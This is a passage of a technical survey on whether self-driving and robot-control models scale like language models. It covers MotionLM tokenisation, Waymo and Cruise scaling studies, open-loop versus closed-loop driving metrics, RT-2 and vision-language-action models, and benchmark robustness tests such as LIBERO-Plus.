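Vance applied the same reasoning to language. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and news reports of an employee shouting racial abuse at a customer are very rare. If reporters write about one such incident a year, and that is a tenth of the total, then to match the employees a chatbot could abuse a customer only once in about 2.5 billion conversations. Vance had worked on an AI system for the chain's drive-through counters, where the language model was not allowed to generate any text and people had to approve every line in advance. The example supports Educating Silicon's point that a chatbot held to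 a driver's standard of reliability would also be very hard to build.

The comparison between drivers and classifiers is less reliable than its ten-digit figure suggests, as readers soon pointed out in the comments on Vance's post. One objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. They make many decisions, and most of the wrong ones can be corrected by the next. Suppose, for illustration, that only one wrong decision in 100,000 ends in a death, because the driver or somebody else corrects the rest. Then a driver who is wrong once in 100,000 decisions will cause one death in 10 billion decisions, and the reliability needed for each decision drops from 99.99999999% to 99.999%. The error rate this allows is about a third of that of Redwood's text model.

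Corrections help most when mistakes are independent. If a car checks the road ten times a second and misses an obstacle at random in one check out of a hundred, it will practically never miss it for a whole second. But if it misses the obstacle because it has never learned what an overturned trailer looks like, all ten checks will probably fail. Errors can also compound, because a mistake can put the car in a situation where its next decisions are worse. The first reply therefore covers most random mistakes, but not the outliers that worried Marcus.

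Other readers gave some of the credit for human reliability to engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and vehicles so that ordinary mistakes don't kill people. One commenter said that people steer more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crash more often, because it is easier to give an extreme command by accident. Surgery also became far less deadly as people improved its tools, procedures and training. Safeguards designed for human mistakes give less protection to a machine that makes different ones. Vance's average for human drivers also includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, and commenters disagreed about whether a driverless car should have to beat that average or a sober professional.

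The last main reply was that people avoid disaster without classifying everything correctly. A driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down, whether it is an overturned trailer, a parade, a loose animal or one of thousands of other things. The driver doesn't have to know which it is, so this one response could deal with a large part of the tail at once. The reader who made this point thought a digit classifier could likewise reach six or seven nines if it were allowed to answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of images.

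Vance doubted it and replied that getting a network to say "I don't know" in a meaningful way was still cutting-edge research. The reader pointed to existing methods that adjust a network's stated confidence to match how often it is right, so that it can decline to answer when its confidence is below, say, 90%. Vance accepted that this would probably work for digits but was less convinced about more complicated tasks.

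## Traffic as next-token prediction, and whether it scales like language, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, driving companies had begun to train networks the way chatbot developers do, by making them predict the next token in a sequence. If this works as well for traffic as for text, self-driving systems should also improve steadily with more data and computation, as language models do.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that the driverless-taxi company Waymo trained to forecast how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next eight seconds. A planner needs such forecasts to choose a safe path, but MotionLM doesn't drive the car itself.

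### Turning movement into tokens

A chatbot's tokens come from a fixed list of word fragments, but a car can be anywhere on a road. Seff and colleagues therefore made a fixed list of movements. They took each road user's position twice a second and measured how far it had moved, forwards and sideways, since the previous reading. They allowed for movements of up to 18 metres in either direction, or about 80 miles per hour, and divided this range into 128 bins about 0.28 metres wide.

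With 128 bins in each direction, the vocabulary would have 16,384 combinations. To shrink it, the team stored only the change of bin from one half-second to the next. Speeds change gradually, so 13 possible changes in each direction were enough, giving a vocabulary of 13 × 13 = 169 tokens.

Suppose a car has been going straight at 10 metres per second, and then speeds up a little and drifts to the left. If the numbers 0 to 12 stand for changes of −6 to +6 bins, the conversion goes like this:

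| | Forwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Previous half-second | 5.0 m, bin 81 | 0 m, bin 64 |
| This half-second | 5.6 m, bin 83 | 0.3 m to the left, bin 65 |
| Change of bin | +2 | +1 |
| Number for that change | 8 | 7 |

The two numbers combine into one token, 13 × 8 + 7 = 111. A car that holds its speed and direction changes neither bin, so it repeatedly produces token 13 × 6 + 6 = 84. An eight-second forecast takes 16 tokens for each road user, and adding up the displacements gives the trajectory. When preparing the training data, the team picked each token to bring the reconstructed position as close as possible to the real one, which stops rounding errors from building up.

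Seff and colleagues suspected that tokens also make compounding error milder, since a model can pick exactly the right one of 169 tokens, just as a language model can pick exactly the right word.

### Predicting several road users together

Let S be the scene, meaning the road layout, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that all the road users produce at step t, and aₜⁿ the token of road user n. MotionLM's probability for a whole future is then

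P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S),

where P(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S) = ∏ₙ P(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S).

The upper line is the language-model formula with a scene added. The lower line treats road users as independent of each other within a single half-second. This is a fair approximation because even an unimpaired driver generally needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. Road users can respond to each other's actions in the next half-second. The model is trained in the same way as a language model.

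Joint prediction matters when two people want the same piece of road. Suppose a turning car and a cyclist crossing its path each go first half the time. A model that forecasts them separately will show both going first, and colliding, in a quarter of its forecasts. In MotionLM, once the car's sampled tokens show it slowing down, the cyclist's next tokens are more likely to show the cyclist continuing. Without this interaction, the model's forecasts had road users overlapping in about 4.0% of scenes, compared with 2.9% for the full model. MotionLM ranked first in the interactive challenge of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, with a main score 6% better than the previous leader's.

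MotionLM predicts each reaction only from what has already happened, which also rules out a dangerous mistake. Suppose a driverless car is waiting behind another vehicle. In recorded traffic, the car behind nearly always moves off when the car in front does. A model that ignores the order of events could predict that if the driverless car advances, the vehicle ahead will too, and this could lead the driverless car to hit it from behind.

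So the architecture and the training objective carried over with few changes, but it was less clear that larger models would perform better. The version behind the main results had 9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than a chatbot has. A version with 27 million did worse because it overfitted, learning peculiarities of its 1.1 million training examples that didn't apply to new ones.

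### Good forecasters that drove badly

A planner can predict a human driver's path accurately and still drive poorly. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan gives each planner an open-loop score for how closely it predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds, and a closed-loop score for how well it drives in 15-second simulations. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

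One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the target gap. The engineer chooses the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. The car accelerates until it nears its target speed or the gap shrinks towards s*, and brakes if the gap gets smaller still. Nothing in the formula is learned, but it drove better than every learned planner the team took from earlier research.

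| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Small network given only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Formula | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction after the first two seconds | 84 | 92 |
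| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 100 | 80 |

In one scene, IDM lost most of its open-loop score because it picked a different lane from the human driver, though it stayed safely in that lane. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in simulation its small errors accumulated until it left the road. PDM-Hybrid corrects the later seconds of a plan. The correction doubled the open-loop score but didn't change how the car drives, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. An earlier version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged open-loop and simulation scores.

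The closed-loop scores also have flaws. The simulator gave every planner perfect knowledge of the map and everything on the road, which suits hand-written rules. PDM-Closed chose its paths with a scoring function much like nuPlan's own and never changed lanes. Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic. Replaying the human driver's path scored only 80, partly because the controller sometimes drifted off it. Dauner and colleagues did not test the planners in unfamiliar towns, where rules and learning might compare differently.

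In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) got a good open-loop score with an even simpler method. Their small network, Ego-MLP, used no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, plus a command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its predicted path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 0.46 metres for UniAD, two leading camera-based systems.

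This is because cars were going straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing the current motion is usually right. VAD had learned to do this too. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images but halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. They then measured how often the planned path hit a kerb, which revealed a difference that the distance error had not. Ego-MLP's paths hit a kerb 2.93% of the time and UniAD's 1.59%.

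These results undermined a lot of research that had ranked planners by how far their paths were from a human driver's. They also raised doubts about MotionLM's approach of learning to match recordings. If a closer match doesn't produce better driving, training larger models to match recordings could be wasted effort.

### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo published a direct test of that in June 2025, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used MotionLM's design to forecast the next eleven seconds of motion for eight road users at a time, based on five seconds of history. Their data came from about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They cut 541 million overlapping training examples from 59.8 million 30-second clips.

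Their method came from research on language models. The loss, which measures how improbable the model found what actually happened, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training examples D roughly as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

A larger model shrinks the middle term and more data shrinks the last one, but nothing the developer does changes E. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model can train on fewer examples, so an intermediate model size gives the lowest loss. The team trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets, the largest a little over 100 times the smallest. For each budget, they plotted loss against model size, fitted a U-shaped curve and found its lowest point.

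Waymo found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.63, and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. (The product is nearly 12 rather than 10 because Waymo estimated the two exponents separately.) The Chinchilla recipe for language models, as *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises it, increases model size and data in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each. Waymo's exponents are uncertain by ±0.08 and ±0.06, so the real difference from language may be small.

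The absolute sizes differ much more. At the same compute budget, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggested that driving takes less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning, and that a model must see a lot of straight driving to encounter the less common manoeuvres. Earlier studies of images, video and other kinds of data had also found that the best model size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 across types of data, with language needing the largest models.

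Small models suit cars because they run quickly on the onboard computer, but the demand for data is harder to meet. Waymo's examples contain about 460 billion tokens, counting both the scene and the predicted movements. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 14 trillion, and Waymo's clips overlap so much that many of their tokens are repeats. This supports the view that driving fell behind language because of the supply of data as well as the nature of the task.

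Other drivers could supply some of the missing data. In a smaller experiment, the team trained models only on the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the Waymo car, and tested how well they predicted the Waymo car. Ten miles of watching others were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

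The study also tested whether extra computation helps when the model is in use, as it does when a chatbot works longer on a hard question. Drawing more sample futures from a small model and grouping them made it competitive with a larger one, but beyond a certain point the larger model was the better use of computation. A car can draw only a limited number of samples because it has to react quickly. MotionLM took about 20 milliseconds to produce 16 sample futures for two road users, and 138 milliseconds to produce 256.

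As the models and data grew together, the loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same percentage. The points curved away from a pure power law, though, and the formula

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

fitted them significantly better. Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero while L∞ remains. Some of that floor could be real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether a pedestrian at the kerb will turn left or right. Baniodeh and colleagues thought that the main causes were more likely the limited data, the overlapping clips and the simplified description of the scene that the models received in place of camera images. If so, better data would lower the floor.

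### Whether a better forecaster is a better driver

To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models further to plan the car's own movements along a given route, then had them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the simulated road users replayed their recorded movements, and others were controlled by a model that imitated people and could react.

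Ten times a second, the driving model generated 128 possible trajectories. The program picked the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route, and carried out its first tenth of a second. The team adjusted the bonus so that all the models drove about equally assertively and differences in assertiveness wouldn't be mistaken for effects of model size.

A scenario counted as a failure if the model made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had, or caused a collision. The number of failures fell as pretraining compute rose, along a curve much like that of the loss. Compute did not vary enough for the team to tell whether this was a power law.

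This appears to contradict the nuPlan results. Baniodeh and colleagues explained that earlier studies had compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective at once, any of which could disturb the relation between the two scores. Their own study changed only the scale of one simple design. The explanation is plausible, and it means both results can be right. IDM and PDM-Open have almost nothing in common, so comparing them can't show what happens when one design gets larger. Likewise, Waymo's result doesn't justify choosing between two different designs by their loss.

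In an experiment at Mercedes-Benz, a driving network completed far more simulated routes when it planned from a less detailed map. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, varied the grid of the overhead map that the network makes from its cameras. The car completed 36% of the routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark with a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and 57% with a grid of 25 by 15. The open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. The version with the finer grid had attended to distant and often irrelevant spots, and the team suspected that it was steering by landmarks it had memorised.

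Open-loop tests have improved since the nuScenes results. NAVSIM, for example, scores a proposed path on safety and progress rather than just on its distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight systems and found that their ranking on NAVSIM largely matched their ranking on Bench2Drive, with a correlation of 0.90, though the sample was small and some pairs swapped places. NAVSIM's progress measure predicted closed-loop results much better (0.83) than its collision measure (0.45), because very cautious planners did well in the open-loop test but ran out of time on the simulated routes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats such scores as useful proxies that can't replace a test in which other road users react.

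Waymo's definition of failure is a more serious limitation of its study. Two of the three conditions measure departure from what a human did, and the models were trained to predict what humans do, so some connection between the loss and the failures was almost guaranteed. A model could fail because it slowed down more than the human did for a child near the road. It would pass if it copied a human's risky overtaking and nobody was hit. Only collisions bear directly on safety, but the study counts all three kinds of failure together.

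Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), went further than the research. It presented the closed-loop result as the first indication that more data and compute can improve driving in the real world. The test used a simulator and models of at most 118 million parameters, which received a ready-made description of the road. The result is good evidence that larger models of this kind imitate drivers better over a half-minute period, including when the models' own actions have changed the situation.

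### DriveGPT and later scaling studies

Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) at Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, had run a similar experiment half a year earlier. In *DriveGPT*, they trained models with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million examples of human driving. These models also predicted one movement token at a time, and above 8 million parameters they did better than a version that produced the whole trajectory at once. This is further evidence that the chatbot architecture suits the task.

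Like Waymo, Huang and colleagues found that performance was limited mainly by the amount of data. With 21 million training examples or fewer, model size made almost no difference. With 42 million examples, increasing model size helped up to 12 million parameters. With all 120 million examples, it helped up to 94 million parameters, so the billion-parameter model was larger than was useful. The loss fell as D^−0.102, where D is the number of training examples, so ten times the data lowered it by about a fifth. They estimated that improving their best result by 20% would take about 1.4 billion more examples.

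Cruise also tested the version with 8 million parameters in a real car. It planned a new path in under 50 milliseconds and drove through dense city traffic, at one point going round two double-parked vehicles while others approached. A separate perception system supplied the positions of surrounding objects. This is a more realistic test than a simulator, but Huang and colleagues presented examples rather than a failure rate over many miles.

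Other studies broadly agree that more data helps, but differ on how long the gains continue. *DriveVLA-W0* lists several that found power-law or similarly regular gains. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from NVIDIA, a fivefold increase to 500,000 video clips cut the average path error from 1.02 to 0.88 metres, but a further increase to 2 million lowered it only to 0.874. The team kept the number of training steps the same, which may have limited the gain from the largest dataset. *SimScale* (2025) also reported diminishing returns from recorded driving, and used simulated camera images as additional examples.

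Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem lies partly in the data and partly in the models. *STELLAR* (2026) scaled up perception, in which a network locates objects around the car in three dimensions. More compute helped, but the strong regularities known from language models did not appear. The paper attributes this to computer-generated labels, which limit data quality, and to the similarity between one stretch of driving and another.

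Holtz and colleagues found that the form of a planner's output also affects how much it gains from more data. Many planners produce a single best path, which can be an average of the paths in the training data. If half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, that average runs straight into it. A diffusion planner, which starts from noise as an image generator does, can produce either path. In closed-loop tests, diffusion planners gained more from additional data than single-path planners did. This difference may explain some of the plateaus in earlier studies, which had not tried diffusion.

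According to *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo gets around the limit on model size in the car by training large teacher models and distilling them into small student models for the road. Waymo reports that distillation makes the students improve much faster with scale.

### What an average loss leaves out

All these curves describe averages, but the problem that had delayed driverless cars was the long tail of rare situations. A falling average is very weak evidence of improvement in situations that are rare enough. Suppose one example in 100,000 shows an unusual hazard, and the model's loss is 10 on those examples and 1 on the rest. The hazards then add only 0.0001 to the average. If the loss on ordinary driving falls by 1%, the average falls by about 0.01, even if the loss on the hazards doubles. Logarithmic loss penalises a confident mistake heavily, but not 100,000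 times as heavily as an ordinary one.

Some evidence suggests that serious errors fall faster than the average error as training data grows. When Huang and colleagues increased the data from 2.2 million to 120 million examples, the average distance error fell by about half, while predicted paths that hit another road user and those that left the road each fell by about 80%. But the gains slowed. The first tenfold increase in data removed 73% of the collisions, and the next increase, nearly sixfold, removed only 27% of the remainder. The collisions were also only predicted, in driving similar to the training data.

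Neither study can test how models handle much rarer events. At the US rate of road deaths, Waymo's 5.6 million miles of training data would be expected to contain 0.06 fatal crashes. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly all would be missing from both the training and test data. A model that generalizes well might still handle them, but its average loss wouldn't show whether it could.

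Developers can also choose their examples instead of simply collecting more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues, in a 2024 study of 30,000 hours of driving, found that adding rare scenarios improved a planner more than adding the same sort of driving at random. This gives rare situations more weight in the average, but only those that someone has already recorded or thought to simulate.

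## What web pretraining gives a robot, 2023 to 2026

The forecasting models at Waymo and Cruise learned only from recorded traffic, which contains very few rare situations. The web has pictures and descriptions of nearly everything that could turn up on a road or in a kitchen. A network that could use this knowledge when it acts might need far fewer recordings of its own task. Researchers have tested this idea extensively on robot arms, where a failed attempt usually does little harm.

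### Movements written as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, introduced the term "vision-language-action model". The team, at Google DeepMind, started with VLMs that could already answer questions about pictures. They trained them to answer one more kind of question, namely what a robot should do next to carry out an instruction. The answer is a string of eight numbers, such as

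1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.

The first of the eight numbers marks whether to end the task. The next three move the gripper along three axes, the three after that rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Each of these seven numbers has 256 possible values, so a movement value near 128 means the arm hardly moves in that direction. The robot carries out the movement and takes a new picture, and the model writes the next eight numbers. MotionLM's motion tokens work similarly, and some driving models write the coordinates of a path as text.

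The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed it with the web data from the VLMs' original training so that the models would keep what they had learned from it. Robot examples made up between half and two-thirds of the mixture.

The RT-2 paper compares RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that learned from the same robot data but was not built on a vision-language model. It also tests versions of RT-2 retrained without some of its ingredients.

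| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | 92% | 32% |
| RT-2, trained on web and robot data together | 55 billion | 91% | 62% |
| The same, but robot data only after pretraining | 55 billion | not tested | 52% |
| RT-2, trained on web and robot data together | 5 billion | not tested | 44% |
| The same, but robot data only after pretraining | 5 billion | not tested | 42% |
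| The same, with no pretraining at all | 5 billion | not tested | 9% |

RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 on unfamiliar tasks, but web knowledge made no difference on familiar ones. The drop to 9% without pretraining probably exaggerates the value of web data, because a network of 5 billion parameters may be too large to learn well from that amount of robot data. RT-1 reached 32% on the same robot data with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

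Some of the tests required knowledge that the robot data did not contain. For example, the robot had to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana to the number that equals two plus one. The largest RT-2 model succeeded in 60% of these tests and RT-1 in 17%.

RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. It could not fold a towel or wipe with one, and it was poor at picking things up by the handle. In a separate test that involved pushing objects around a table, the robot correctly went to a pen but let it roll off the edge. Brohan and colleagues had expected this. Captions and photographs show what things are, but contain little about the forces and motions needed to handle them. Similarly, a driving model trained this way might recognise an overturned trailer but misjudge how quickly the car can stop on a wet road.

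The model was also slow. Its largest version ran on a cluster of computers that the robot contacted over a network, and output one to three movement commands a second.

### Whether a better VLM makes a better robot

If web knowledge helps, VLMs with more of it should control robots better. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching the same simple adapter to 24 VLMs, nine of them well-known base models and the rest mostly fine-tuned variants. The adapter gives the VLM one extra token to process with the camera image and instruction, then uses a small network to convert the result into the robot's next few movements. It adds less than 1% to the number of parameters, so differences in the robots' performance should come mainly from the VLMs.

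All the tests took place in simulation. In Calvin, the robot attempts chains of five tasks in a scene whose colours differ from those in training, and the score is how many tasks it completes. For SimplerEnv, the model trains on recordings of a real robot and then attempts four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks with several steps each.

| VLM | Parameters trained | Calvin (of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
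|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55% | 44% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 billion | 3.86 | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
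| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

Kosmos-2, the smallest VLM and one of the oldest, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and a close second on LIBERO-Long. The largest model won none of the three. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between these scores and the VLMs' results on general question-answering tests was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for LIBERO-Long. VLMs with better general ability therefore tended to be better at control on Calvin, but not on the other two benchmarks.

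Nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the team could only approximate the general ability of Kosmos-2 and the PaliGemma models, because those models had no scores on most of the tests. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Much of Kosmos-2's lead there came from stacking one cube on another, which it managed in 7 of 24 attempts and the Qwen models never did. The SimplerEnv ranking could easily change if the test were repeated, but the data still gives no sign that larger or more knowledgeable models control robots better in general.

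Extra training on robot-related questions didn't help either. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5VL on several collections of questions about pointing, distances and robot movements. One collection raised the 3-billion-parameter version's score on its own test by 60%, but the model then completed 3.76 tasks on Calvin, down from 3.86. All the other collections also lowered the Calvin score slightly. Answering questions about what a robot should do and controlling the robot seem to be fairly separate skills.

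Pretraining mattered a great deal. The team trained three of the models from random starting weights and, separately, froze parts of the pretrained models so that robot training could not change them.

| Version | Qwen2.5VL-3B | Qwen2.5VL-7B | PaliGemma-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, everything trainable | 3.86 / 48% | 4.06 / 47% | 3.51 / 55% |
| No pretraining | 1.38 / 16% | 1.77 / 18% | 1.13 / 15% |
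| Pretrained, vision encoder frozen | 2.86 / 24% | 2.82 / 26% | 0.50 / 13% |
| Pretrained, word embeddings frozen | 3.85 / 47% | 3.87 / 49% | 3.49 / 52% |

In each cell, the number before the slash is the Calvin score and the percentage is the SimplerEnv score. The vision encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into tokens. Freezing it during robot training cut the Qwen models' success on SimplerEnv by about half. PaliGemma-1 did worse with a frozen vision encoder than with no pretraining. So the web-trained visual features are a useful starting point for control, but only if robot training can change them.

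This might have been because the VLMs had learned from photographs and the tests used computer graphics. To check, the team trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs before attaching the adapter. When this extra training could change only the language network, the SimplerEnv score with a frozen vision encoder barely moved, from 27.6% to 28.0%. When it could also change the vision encoder, the score rose to 45.7%. Since the extra training used real photographs, the problem was mostly the visual features the encoder had learned, not the switch to computer graphics. Features good enough for captioning a picture of a cup on a table may not locate the cup's rim to within a centimetre or so, which a robot must do to grip it.

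The paper concludes that vision is the bottleneck and language matters less. The claim about language has weaker support, because the team froze the word embeddings, which are only the table that converts words into numbers, and left the much larger language network trainable. The study is also limited by its lack of real robots, which the team avoided so that others could reproduce the results.

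### How robot training erases web knowledge

Because robot training has to change the pretrained network, it can also damage what the network knew. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, measured this loss with emojis. Emojis are everywhere on the web and almost absent from robot data, so a robot that can tell them apart must have learned to do so from the web. In the main test, which ran in simulation, the robot picks up a cube and places it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. The team split the result into two factors:

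overall success = execution × recognition.

Execution is the share of attempts that end with the cube on any card, and recognition is the share of those in which the card is the right one. A robot choosing at random would score one in three on recognition.

A simpler version on a real robot asked the arm only to touch the right card. The results for emojis that were not in the robot's fine-tuning data were:

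| Training method | Touched a card | Chose the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| VLM frozen | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Trained on picture questions as well | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Movements as number tokens | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Extra target: a compact code for the overall movement | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The robot with standard training moved perfectly but chose the right emoji no more often than chance. In a separate check, the original VLM had described about 90% of the emojis well enough to pick out the right one. After robot training, that knowledge could no longer guide the arm.

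Freezing the VLM preserved more of its pretrained knowledge but slowed learning. In simulation, the frozen versions needed about 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up a cube and put it down, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the standard version. Harder movements would presumably be even more difficult to learn. In *VLM4VLA*, freezing the vision encoder made control much worse. Developers want the network to change enough to control a robot's hand, but not so much that it loses pretrained knowledge such as what a pineapple is.

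Mixing in picture questions, as RT-2 had done, gave the best result of the five. But the extra questions asked the model to name the emojis, which is the knowledge the test measures. They helped only when the pictures showed emojis printed on cards on the robot's table, and the same questions about ordinary emoji images made no difference. Developers can protect knowledge this way if they know in advance what knowledge the robot will need, but in an open-ended task they usually don't.

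Writing movements as number tokens did not help by itself, which suggests that RT-2's success on unfamiliar objects came more from its pretraining and mixed data than from the text format. RT-2 seems to have forgotten less than the emoji robot. When its robot training left out the web data, success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 62% to 52% in the largest version, but by only two percentage points in the 5-billion-parameter version.

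### Robots that know the test by heart

By 2025, many robot models scored over 90% on LIBERO, the benchmark family that includes LIBERO-Long. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions too small to see. They changed the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings by larger but still reasonable amounts, and tested the models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, the last two from the company Physical Intelligence.

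Success often fell to zero. When the team put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been and told the robot to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle had been. It fetched the dressing just as readily when the instruction read "fdsgfdsgsd". A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when asked to do one after the other. π0.5 did somewhat better than the others. In one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

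*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on the same benchmark, changing one thing at a time. The middle column below shows the effect of removing the robot's wrist camera.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Arm's starting position | 37% | 44% | 7% |
| Angle of the main camera | 60% | 17% | 16% |
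| Layout of objects | 77% | 72% | 70% |
| Image noise | 77% | 51% | 79% |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 73% | 61% |
| Lighting | 86% | 68% | 80% |
| Background | 92% | 93% | 79% |

Changing the arm's starting position hurt performance the most overall. This is the drift problem of imitation learning again, and pretraining on web images and text does little to solve it.

OpenVLA-OFT scored well with reworded instructions because it wasn't using the words, so the score doesn't show a benefit from language pretraining. Fei and colleagues gave the model a blank instruction, and in one group of tasks its success hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the soup anyway.

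One likely reason is that a model can succeed on its training data without using the instruction. A demonstration may contain hundreds or thousands of images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, measured the effect with short instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". Their standard model moved to the correct side 98% of the time with the matching image and 63% of the time with no image, where guessing would give 50%. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it moved to the correct side 35% of the time, so it followed the image more often than the instruction.

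To fix this, they taught the model to connect words to movements without pictures. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short pieces, removed the images, and gave each piece a description such as "lift" or "rotate". A model pretrained on both these pieces and ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 83% of real-robot tasks, 45 percentage points more than the same model without either kind of pretraining. The data for both kinds came from robots. The language ability the VLM had gained from the web hadn't been enough to connect words to movements.

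Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 96.8% on the original tasks and 80.0% on the altered ones for a model with no training on the alterations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% and 87.8% for a world action model, which predicts how a scene will develop and chooses movements. In the same comparison, π0.5 scored about 86% on the altered tasks. The ΔWAM model succeeded 96% of the time when the arm started in a different position.

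The collapse of 2025 was thus partly due to particular models and training methods, and later work has repaired much of it. The remaining gap looks larger when measured by failures. The alterations raised the failure rate from 3% to 20% in *RoboSeed* and from 2% to 12% in *ΔWAM*, or about six- or sevenfold. The test also uses seven known kinds of alteration, so developers can prepare for them. Adding altered examples to the training data raised one model's score from 73.1% to 82.7%, according to *MemoryVLA++* (2026), but this may not help with kinds of change that the test does not include.

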